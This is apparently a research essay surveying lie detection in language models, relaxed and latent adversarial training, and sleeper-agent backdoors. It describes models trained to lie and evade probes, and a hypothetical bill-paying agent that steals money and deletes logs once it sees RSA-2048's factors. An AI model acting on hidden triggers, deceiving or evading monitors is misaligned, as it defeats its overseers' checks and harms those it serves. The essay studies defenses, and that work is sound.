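So they trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One type believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a first-person sentence into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly. Models given a belief about the user's gender also acted on it when answering new kinds of question, in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for a newer one.

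The table shows median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

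Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, all the detectors did better on instructed lies when the model was more capable. This is mildly encouraging, since a method that works only on weak models would be of little use. On trained lies, the Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores tended to be higher for lies than for honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two.

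Fine-tuning wasn't the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions instead of fine-tuning to produce the gender lies, the Apollo probe was still near chance, so it was already bad at detecting that kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed lies, which suggests that fine-tuning did weaken the signal it relied on.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82. This result is partly an artefact, because the experimenters had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Any such test bed has this problem, because experimenters can prove that a model holds a hidden belief only by detecting it, which limits them to lies that some method already catches.

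Role-play tests more directly whose beliefs a probe reads. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. Lennart Bürger, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the earlier study whose probe did well on role-played lies. The new results suggest that such success depends heavily on how the test separates the character's beliefs from the truth.

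A model can also mislead without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without making false statements. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss this kind of deception.

### Models that withhold what they know

Experimenters induced the lies in these tests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead used open models that Chinese developers had already trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models often refuse to answer or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

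Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions on twelve subjects and kept the 100 that the model Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten for tuning and 90 for testing. For the correct answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model and had another model check them. They then tried to get these facts out of two Qwen models in several ways:

- They wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue.
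- They dropped the chat format and had the model complete a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one.
- They put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the censored one.
- They fine-tuned the model on general examples of honesty.

All four methods could draw out more facts, though not equally well on both models. Over ten answers per question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts by default and 73% after honesty fine-tuning. None of the methods used material about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. Some methods may have worked by disrupting the model's usual way of answering rather than by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with random conversations also helped. No method removed all the falsehoods.

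The simplest way to detect the false answers was to show the model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as using an uncensored model as the judge. Asking the model to confess worked less well, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements nearly matched the first method on the smaller model but did worse on the larger one. Their main advantage was that they used less compute, because the model didn't have to write a long assessment.

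Asking the models differently therefore worked at least as well as reading their activations. But these models weren't trying to outwit an investigator. The facts are also widely documented outside China, so a probe that tracked what well-informed outsiders believe would have caught the same falsehoods as one that tracked the truth.

In other cases, asking a model what it knows doesn't work. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the words that fit given definitions. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". But it could pick "unilateralism" from a list of four, and it produced the word in 20 of 20 attempts when told that it began with u. When given the option to say that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it still answered "isolationism".

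Across the six main models, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating failed attempts from successful ones, but signals computed from the model did separate them. Neither reliably showed which of the missing words a model would recognise. A signal that an answer is wrong may therefore not show whether the model has the right one.

### Features that stand in for truth

The best-known early criticism of truth probes was that they failed on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts they hadn't seen in training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on the affirmative versions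 of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but these were only 53–60% accurate on the negated facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training sentences. Bürger and colleagues largely solved this problem by training on both kinds of sentence. They knew what to correct because the earlier test had revealed the confusion. Where people can't label the answers, a similar confusion could go unnoticed.

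Levinstein and Herrmann also ask whether language models have beliefs for a probe to find. They reject some well-known arguments that models can't have them, because a system may need to track the truth to do something else well. They think whether a given model does so is largely an empirical question. It is harder to answer for a model than for a person. If somebody keeps buying shares in an index fund, we can infer that they expect it to rise, whatever they say. A language model's behaviour consists only of text, so there is less to check its statements against. The French translation test is an attempt to provide such a check.

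Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to fifty questions. They then used the resulting direction to choose answers to new questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, this method was right 72–81% of the time, compared with 29–40% for choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

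The researchers had to take the fifty questions from TruthfulQA itself to get this result. A direction learned from school science questions worked on related subjects but not on TruthfulQA, and in two small models it was almost at right angles to the direction learned from TruthfulQA. One would expect this if the science direction tracked accepted belief, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. The activations contained the information needed to reject misconceptions, but finding it required labels from people who already knew the correct answers.

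In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Some false answers produce activations that largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detectors miss them. Other false answers produce activations that form a distinct cluster, and these are easy to detect. If they are right, a probe would be worst at detecting false answers that draw on the same recall as true ones.

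### What activations add

Even an accurate probe may add nothing to what a user can already see. Models make more mistakes on hard questions and in long solutions, so a probe could predict errors just by detecting difficulty or length in the activations (also called hidden states). Several studies in 2026 therefore measured how much activations improve on such easily observed signals.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combines the signals available from the output and then adds hidden states. On a task that depended on whether a particular identifier exists in a database, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only the largest passed the study's stricter test. Probes did well by themselves on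 the identifier task, but for Qwen, knowing only which identifier was involved gave an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe's high accuracy in isolation is weak evidence of what it contributes.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds no clear benefit from using small models' hidden states to predict whether their answers are correct. Predictions were 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline, which included the question's difficulty category, but 2.5 points worse on obscure questions alone, and both differences are within the noise. The paper gives a good reason to expect this. A model's computation must contain its decision to refuse or invent an answer, but it need not represent whether the answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

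*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states early in the reasoning help to separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question. Difficulty can't explain this, because it is constant within a question. Across questions, however, these hidden states add little to a baseline that includes difficulty.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses a task where the proposed answer alone gives no clue to whether it is right. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges a statement about where the ant ends up. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, a probe scored 0.70, against 0.59 for the model's own output (0.5 is chance). On long paths, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54, so there was little hidden knowledge to find. When models wrote free answers instead, ten simple features of the visible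 text did at least as well as the probes.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues reported a more favourable result in November 2026, in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. To try to prevent probes from using surface cues, they collected a model's own answers to trivia questions and added the word "True" or "False" after each one. The probe had to classify the added word as appropriate or not. They added "True" to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither the length of an answer nor the added word could reveal the label by itself. They trained small nonlinear probes on one dataset, TriviaQA, and tested them on two others. The table gives the range of AUROC across three models with 2 to 3 billion weights.

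| Questions | Probes with the added word | Conventional probes |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.69–0.76 | 0.62–0.77 |
| HaluEval | 0.68–0.74 | 0.61–0.69 |
| PopQA | 0.57–0.68 | 0.54–0.64 |

The new probes did better in five of the six comparisons on unfamiliar datasets, which is progress on transfer. But even with a score of 0.74, a probe comparing a case where the added word fits the answer with one where it doesn't will rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

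Despite the balancing, a probe could also do well without any representation of correctness. If short answers are right 70% of the time and long ones 30%, a nonlinear probe could accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones, and it would be right 70% of the time. Difficulty could provide the same kind of shortcut. The experiment therefore shows that some signal carries over between datasets, but doesn't establish that the signal is knowledge of the truth.

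### Alarms and assurances

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector can be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to something that accompanies lying rather than to lying itself. The stronger hope is that it can support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal".

The evidence supports the weaker hope when developers have tested the probe on labelled cases like the ones they expect. When GLM 5.1, a large open model, was instructed to lie, the best detector that didn't read the model's written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. That could mean, for example, that it misses 17% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, about one in thirteen flagged answers would be a lie. This is good enough to select answers for a closer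 look.

The stronger hope requires a known error rate on the cases that matter, and the results on trained lies show how much that rate can change with the cases. Also, none of Cooney and colleagues' models had been trained against the detectors. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) confirms that such training can produce a model that evades a probe.

A developer would need correctly labelled examples of vault thefts that no person can detect to measure how often a probe misses them. Without those labels, an alarm from the probe is still a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is no assurance that nothing was stolen, because a probe that had learned to imitate human judgement would also miss thefts that people can't detect.

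## The proposal for relaxed adversarial training

Debate and eliciting latent knowledge both aim to help people judge what a model tells them. But even a perfect judge sees only what the model does on the inputs that come up, and a model can do well on every training input and still behave disastrously on another. Relaxed adversarial training is a proposal for finding such behaviour and training it away before it occurs in real use.

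### Acceptable behaviour

No training method can rule out every mistake, so Christiano asks only that the model always behave acceptably. For a self-driving car, crashing is tragic but acceptable in this sense, while deliberately covering up the crash is not. He mainly wants to exclude failures in which a system still acts competently but pursues a goal nobody intended.

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, adopts Christiano's two conditions for a useful standard of acceptability. First, developers should be happy with any model that always meets the standard and earns a high reward on average. Second, meeting the standard shouldn't make a hard task much harder. The second condition seems to hold for chess, since avoiding killing the opponent doesn't get harder as a program gets better at the game.

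Developers could simply give unacceptable behaviour a low score during ordinary training. Hubinger calculates how well this would work if training inputs and real inputs came from the same distribution. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on all n training inputs and then handles m real ones. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable act on the real inputs is m/(m + n + 1). With a million training inputs and 10,000 real ones, that is about 1%. With a million of each, it is about 50%. If a disaster required two separate unacceptable acts, the 1% would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

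This calculation fails if the model can tell training from use. A model that plans ahead might have picked up an unintended goal, and might behave well in training because misbehaving would lead gradient descent to change that goal. It would wait for a sign that training was over before pursuing it.

### Inputs that nobody can construct

*low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's posts, describes a method that would make the problem easy if computing power were unlimited. Before each episode, developers would run the agent on every possible state of its environment and add every catastrophe to the training data with a very low reward. These catastrophes would happen only in simulation, so they would do no harm. But there are far too many states to try, even for an agent that only plays chess.

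Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a targeted one. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) defines it as training on examples generated by an adversary to improve worst-case performance. The adversary, which can be a person or another model, looks for inputs on which the model being trained misbehaves.

A hypothetical agent reads invoices, emails and the news and pays a company's bills. It has paid millions of bills correctly in training. But its weights also contain a rule, adapted from one of Christiano's examples: if the input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, send all the money to an outside account and delete the logs. RSA-2048 is the number from Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated argument. Its factors are easy to check, but nobody could find them when Christiano wrote the example. The agent's trainers couldn't have supplied the factors,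 so their appearance would be convincing evidence that the agent was no longer in training.

The adversary tries forged invoices, future dates and emails saying that testing has finished, but the agent keeps paying bills. Even if the adversary finds the rule for when to steal in the agent's weights, it can't trigger the theft without factoring RSA-2048. Years later someone publishes the factors, and the agent reads about them in the news and steals the money.

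Any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce would work the same way. One example, from the notes on Christiano's posts, is a blockchain of a certain length, which will exist by 2030 but is practically impossible to fake before then. Hubinger gives another example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so an adversary couldn't have shown that a triggering input existed.

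### Describing the input instead

Christiano's solution is to relax the adversary's task. The adversary no longer has to produce the input and may describe it instead. The description is called a pseudo-input, and it stands for the whole set of inputs that fit it. For the bill-paying agent, training would go like this:

1. The adversary examines the agent and proposes the description "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048".
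2. An overseer works out what the agent would do on an input of that kind. Since there is no such input to run, the overseer has to reason from the agent's internals.
3. The overseer concludes that the agent would steal the money, and the agent receives a penalty.
4. Training changes the weights to reduce the penalty, and the adversary looks for another description.

If this works, the rule is gone before anyone factors the number.

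The adversary needs some limits. It might offer the description "an input that would make the agent steal", and every agent behaves badly on inputs that fit this, by definition. Christiano therefore sets two requirements. It must still be fairly easy for an agent to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and if there is a description on which it would misbehave, the adversary must be able to find it easily. These pull against each other, because a wider choice of descriptions helps the adversary but makes the agent's task harder. (Christiano also suggested letting the adversary change some of the agent's internal computation directly, which later became latent adversarial training.)

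### The penalty as a formula

In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 if the overseer judges the agent unacceptable on the adversary's description and 0 otherwise. Hubinger replaces this with a probability, so that situations count for more if they are likely to arise:

penalty(M) = P(α(x) | x ∼ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy)

Here M is the model, x is an input drawn from those it will receive in use ("deploy"), and α(x) means that x fits the adversary's description, α. C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. The first factor is the probability that an input fits the description, and the second is the probability that M behaves unacceptably on an input that fits. The overseer estimates both. The overseer could be a person who consults the model, or the model strengthened by a method such as debate.

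Suppose the overseer expects one document in 10,000 to contain the factors of RSA-2048 and is 90% sure that the agent would steal the money after reading one. The penalty is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009, or 90 expected thefts per million documents.

The formula also makes the limits on descriptions less important. The description "an input that would make the agent steal" has a second factor of 1, but for a trustworthy agent the first factor is close to zero, so the penalty is also close to zero.

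The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behaviour. It can't exceed the total probability of unacceptable behaviour, and the adversary tries to find the description that brings it closest to that total. Hubinger wrote that the product equals the total only if some description picks out exactly the inputs on which the model misbehaves. A commenter corrected this, since the two are also equal if the description covers all of those inputs and some others, as "any input at all" does.

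So in principle the adversary is unnecessary, because the overseer could estimate the total probability directly. Hubinger discusses this option but gives two reasons for keeping the adversary. The adversary must present its case in a form the overseer can check, and developers can train it separately by rewarding it for descriptions that raise the estimate. ARC now hopes to train models to reduce an estimated probability of catastrophe, without needing an example of a catastrophe.

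### What a guarantee would require

For a low penalty to guarantee anything, the adversary must be able to find the situations in which the agent would misbehave. The overseer must recognise unacceptable behaviour and must not underestimate its probability. Training must also be able to find a good agent, and the overseer must be able to confirm that it is good.

The first two requirements are difficult because Hubinger builds both the adversary and the overseer from the model being examined. The advantage is that an overseer with access to all the model's knowledge should have information about any trigger the model checks for. But if the model is untrustworthy, the overseer may be too. Hubinger proposes having an older copy that developers already trust inspect the model. If the model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can deceive that copy, the copy inspects it after 999. If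 the copy finds a problem, it can locate where it began by repeatedly halving the range of steps, which takes about ten checks. Training then restarts from just before that point.

The overseer should also distrust any model it doesn't understand. A bad model then can't pass by hiding its rule about RSA-2048, because the overseer approves only models in which it would have seen such a rule. Good models also become harder to approve, since the overseer has to understand them too. Hubinger considers the most critical condition to be that some good model can be shown to be good. The overseer must be able to inspect this model without that making it much worse at its job or much harder to train.

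The scheme therefore depends on transparency, the ability to understand a model's internal computation. Hubinger suggests inspecting the trained model, rewarding transparency during training, or designing the network so that its parts have known functions. For the bill-paying agent, the overseer would need to see which facts affect its payments, what it is trying to achieve, and what it would do in situations that nobody can stage. A linear probe that separates true statements from false ones provides very little of this information.

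Christiano's reason for optimism was that gradient descent makes a model intelligent only by improving what it does on training inputs, so a part that never runs in training can't be intelligent. If a model would fail in a competent, goal-directed way under some condition, he argued, it must in some sense be testing for that condition during training. The bill-paying agent checks every training document for the factors, so there is a computation to detect even though the factors never appear. *low vs high stakes alignment* quotes the argument but questions whether it is true, and adds that it would be important to know.

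One of Hubinger's own hard cases casts doubt on the proposal. A model might have no hidden plan, but form one if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. The overseer would find no rule or check in such a model, so it would have to predict what the model might come to think in every situation the model could encounter.

### Keeping the model correctable

Developers still have to decide what the overseer should count as unacceptable. One candidate is any attempt by the system to stop people from correcting it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people shut it down, retrain it or fix mistakes they made in building it, even when this would interfere with its goals.

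Corrigibility suits relaxed adversarial training because it may be easier to recognise than good performance. An overseer might not know which investment is best, but could still see that deleting logs is an attempt to escape correction. Christiano hopes that a model can stay well away from such actions while it improves at its task. If the model never undermines the people correcting it, they can fix its other mistakes by retraining, as in the low-stakes setting.

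A commenter on Hubinger's post gave another reason to choose this standard. The proposal seems to require people to decide in advance what would be acceptable in future worlds that they can't understand, even with powerful assistants. Perhaps behaviour should count as acceptable only if it responds in the right way to people's continuing feedback. People could then postpone most of those judgements until the situations arose.

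The standard doesn't cover the slow deterioration that Christiano warned of in the low-stakes setting, because it can happen through many small changes, none of which has to interfere with oversight.

### Objections to the proposal

Another commenter thought the contest was unfair to the adversary because proposing something is usually much harder than checking it, as with problems in NP. The adversary has to come up with situations in which the model would misbehave, while the model only has to recognise one when it occurs, and may not be able to predict that it would misbehave there. In a conversation with the commenter, Hubinger pointed to the case of a model that turns bad only after learning or thinking more. The commenter conceded that, apart from that case, a model may have to come up with the triggering situation itself before it can plan to misbehave in it. If the model were transparent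 enough, the adversary could then find the situation by inspecting it. This argument covers the agent with the RSA-2048 rule but not the case Hubinger raised, and the commenter asked how large a challenge that case was.

A more serious objection is that training on the overseer's verdict could make bad behaviour harder to detect, because it rewards models that the overseer misjudges as well as models that are acceptable. This would be a form of reward hacking. The reply under the post accepted this as one of the main concerns, but argued that the overseer only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model isn't trying to trick it, and developers face only the usual risk that training exploits accidental errors in a score. The reply expressed hope that developers could manage this risk by enforcing some easily verified property that rules out deception, such as myopia,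 which roughly means caring only about the immediate task.

That seems too optimistic to me, because the accidental errors may be enough. Models trained against a lie detector have learned to evade it, and gradient descent can produce that result without the model planning it. Christiano had similarly worried that many rounds of training might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought that unless developers were very confident in their methods, they should treat a catastrophic flaw as a near miss and seriously rework the project, rather than train the flaw away and carry on. The notes on his posts point out that a company racing competitors may not do that.

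The formula is also circular, because its first factor depends on the inputs the model will meet in use, and these depend partly on the model that training produces. A commenter worried that this could make the process unstable. Once the adversary proposes a situation, training makes that situation less of a threat, so the adversary stops proposing it and the threat may return. As one solution, the commenter suggested asking what would happen if training stopped now and the current model went into use.

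The same commenter reported that Hubinger already preferred a version without pseudo-inputs, in which the overseer directly inspects the model for a property such as myopia. This avoids the circularity, and the adversary no longer has to imagine situations. But the overseer still has to understand the model well enough to tell whether it has the property, which is the hardest requirement.

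## Adversarial training on inputs and on activations

No overseer yet understands a model well enough for relaxed adversarial training, so researchers have worked on easier versions of the problem. They first paid people to write inputs that made a model fail, and later used an algorithm to alter the model's activations.

### Stories without injuries

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early experiment with human adversaries on a task proposed by Christiano. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The new sentence must never describe a character being injured, so injury stands in for a catastrophe. A second network, the classifier, estimates the probability that each proposed sentence describes an injury, and the system discards any sentence that scores above a threshold. The system fails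 when the classifier misses an injury.

The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly without injuries, and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

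After each round, they trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far. They could use a very strict threshold of about 0.2%. At that threshold, the classifier rejected roughly a quarter of harmless snippets, but readers liked the remaining sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
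| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The first row gives little evidence about whether adversarial training helped. With only two misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, and the first classifier already did as well as the last. The times are better evidence, since failures took twice as long to find. But a worst-case guarantee requires that no failures exist, and a contractor with the tool still needed less than half an hour to find one.

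Redwood's researchers had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. They later judged that they had fallen well short of this and that their first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this passage a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. They also found that the classifier had hardly learned from the adversarial examples. With the threshold at 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a held-out set as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks.

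The researchers didn't count the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work, because they saw mistakes in how they had carried it out. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, the classifier was small, and the researchers had retrained it too rarely to force the contractors into new tactics.

The choice of task also limited what the experiment could show about Christiano's proposal. Christiano mainly wanted to rule out competent failures, but a classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer mistakes of this kind. Redwood's researchers concluded that future experiments should use tasks where causing the catastrophe takes skill, so that a model could avoid it just by not trying.

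### The Agent and the Surgeon

Redwood's adversaries had to produce real passages. They could never have exposed the bill-paying agent that steals money once it reads the factors of RSA-2048, because they couldn't have supplied the factors. A pseudo-input can describe that situation without supplying the factors, but the overseer then has to work out what the agent would do.

In June 2022, Adam Jermyn proposed a way to avoid that reasoning. His proposal develops Christiano's suggestion that the adversary might change the agent's internal computation. He called the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. While the Agent processes an ordinary input, the Surgeon changes some of the Agent's activations, for example by adding 5 to one of them. The Agent finishes the computation with the altered activations, and training penalises any bad behaviour that results.

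Suppose one activation in the bill-paying agent is high when the factors have appeared. The Surgeon can raise it while the agent reads an ordinary invoice. The agent then tries to steal the money during training, without anyone having to factor a number or predict what the agent would do.

If the aim is a model that never writes the word "kill", a Surgeon with unrestricted access to the last layer can always force the word out, and the model learns nothing useful. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change only perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. But too many restrictions would leave the Surgeon unable to reach the switch. He hoped experiments on small models would show where to set the limits.

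A commenter asked why this training wouldn't favour models whose internals are so scrambled that no simple change to them has a predictable effect. The reply was that an agent could arrange this only if it knew its own activations and could control them. That doesn't answer the question, which was about what gradient descent favours, not what the agent intends. Jermyn accepted that the method can't fix a model that is already robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use it from the start of training.

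### A game inside the training loop

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested the idea on image and text models. They credit posts on it by Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn. Other researchers had used the same kind of training since 2018 to protect image classifiers from small distortions of a picture, but Casper and colleagues wanted to protect against failures that developers hadn't thought of.

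They split the network into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into the activations at a chosen layer, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. Training then solves

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, xᵢ is a training input and yᵢ is the desired output. The adversary chooses δᵢ, a list of numbers that it adds to the activations. The length of δᵢ, ‖δᵢ‖, may not exceed ε, the bound on the Surgeon. The loss L is high when the output is far from yᵢ. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary adds its change to xᵢ rather than to the activations.

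Nobody can solve both halves exactly, so training alternates between them:

1. Run the model on a batch of inputs up to the chosen layer.
2. Find out which small change to the activations would raise the loss fastest, and move δ that way. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. Repeat several times.
3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
4. Take a new batch and start again.

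Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the rest of the model refuses a request if 3a + 4b − 5 is positive. A harmful request produces a = 1 and b = 1, which gives a score of 2, so the model refuses. If the activations can be changed by a vector of length up to ε = 0.5, the worst possible change is (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers the score to −0.5, and the model complies. Training might replace the −5 with −4. The worst change then leaves a score of 0.5, so the model refuses this request under every allowed change. A change of length 1 could still make the model comply, and the model would also refuse some harmless requests that it answered before.

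A formula gives the worst change in this example, but in a deep network, step 2 finds a bad change that may not be the worst. A network that withstands that change could still fail on one that step 2 didn't try. Step 2 also takes a lot of computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that repeating it eight times takes about two-thirds of the total.

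In the version that Casper and colleagues tested, the adversary tries to make the model do anything other than the right thing. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead paired each prompt x with a good reply y and a harmful reply ỹ, and had the adversary aim for ỹ. The adversary looks for the δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), which makes ỹ as likely as possible, and training then makes y likely despite that δ. They altered four evenly spaced layers, with a separate bound on the size of δ at each, and only while the model was processing the prompt.

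### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. It is the closest experimental equivalent of the bill-paying agent's rule, except that experimenters know the trigger and can check whether later training has removed the behaviour.

Early in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models with a backdoor that made them act harmfully when, for example, the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. They then behaved well on the adversary's inputs but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so the training had hidden the problem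 from the developers. Critics of relaxed adversarial training had worried about this failure, and it occurred in models that had no reason of their own to deceive anyone.

Casper and colleagues implanted eight backdoors in each of their models, then continued training on clean data without the triggers, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations. For text, even ordinary adversarial training altered the numbers that represent the input words, because gradient methods can't edit words directly. They plotted a curve of the best available trade-offs between normal performance and resistance to the backdoors, and measured the area under it. For image backdoors triggered by an added patch, latent adversarial training improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For those triggered by a natural feature, the advantage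 was 1.5%. On Redwood's injury data, it was about 1%.

In a model that generates text, latent training removed backdoors better on one dataset and ordinary adversarial training did better on another, although the backdoors were the same. With some settings, all three methods, including the random changes, strengthened a backdoor. Casper and colleagues also found that latent training was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose ε.

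Giving the adversary a target helped considerably. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that another team had trained to write harmful replies whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. Without using the keywords, they trained the models to prefer harmless replies while the adversary pushed the activations towards harmful replies. A separate network then scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. For one model, replies to prompts containing the keyword scored −10.1 before this training, −4.3 after the same training without the adversary, and 2.5 after training with the adversary.

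Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest latent adversarial training is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". That claim is stronger than their experiment supports. The keywords still had an effect, since the model that scored 2.5 with its keyword scored 4.0 without it, and another scored 0.0 with its keyword and 3.9 without. The researchers also knew roughly what harm to expect, and used a collection of harmful text to direct the adversary. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor might not know whether it leads to violent text, a subtle bug or a bank transfer. The researchers also didn't test the models that Hubinger and colleagues had built.

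### Harmful requests and unwanted knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained chat models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave a harmful answer to several kinds of request. For the last column, they combined latent training with a similar attack on the numbers that represent the input words, so the improvement isn't due to latent training alone.

| Request | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both attacks |
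|---|---|---|---|
| Made directly | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| With machine-optimised text added | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| With the reply already begun | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

The method reduced general ability modestly, with accuracy on a broad test of knowledge falling from 63.8% to 61.3%. On the older Llama-2 model, it did as well as or better than a strong competing method on all but one measure. The competing method needed more than 700 times as much computation because it had to search for actual text, which is much slower than adjusting activations. The researchers could still get their Llama-3 model to answer harmful requests using prompts written by hand.

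They then tried to make a model forget dangerous knowledge of biology. The model initially scored 62.5% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. A standard unlearning method lowered the score to 37.4%, and adding the latent adversary lowered it to 26.9%, close to guessing. But after brief retraining on two examples, the score rose to 55.4%, compared with 63.0% for the model trained without the adversary. Averaged over methods and subjects, this retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without latent training and 59.9% with it. The knowledge was evidently still there, though harder to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but don't yet confirm, the hypothesis that latent training removes the parts of a network responsible for bad behaviour.

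### What replaced the description and the overseer

The experiments kept the proposal's basic plan of searching for failures outside the set of real inputs. As Casper and colleagues note, many combinations of activations can't result from any input, so the adversary in latent adversarial training can explore situations that nobody could construct. Pseudo-inputs had the same purpose in the proposal. The experiments changed the other parts of the proposal more.

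| Part of the method | Hubinger's proposal | Latent adversarial training with a target |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary supplies | A description of a set of inputs | A change to the activations, of length at most ε |
| Whether the situation could arise | The overseer estimates its probability | Nobody estimates it, and ε and the choice of layer take its place |
| What counts as unacceptable | The overseer judges the model's behaviour | The loss measures how likely a chosen harmful reply is |
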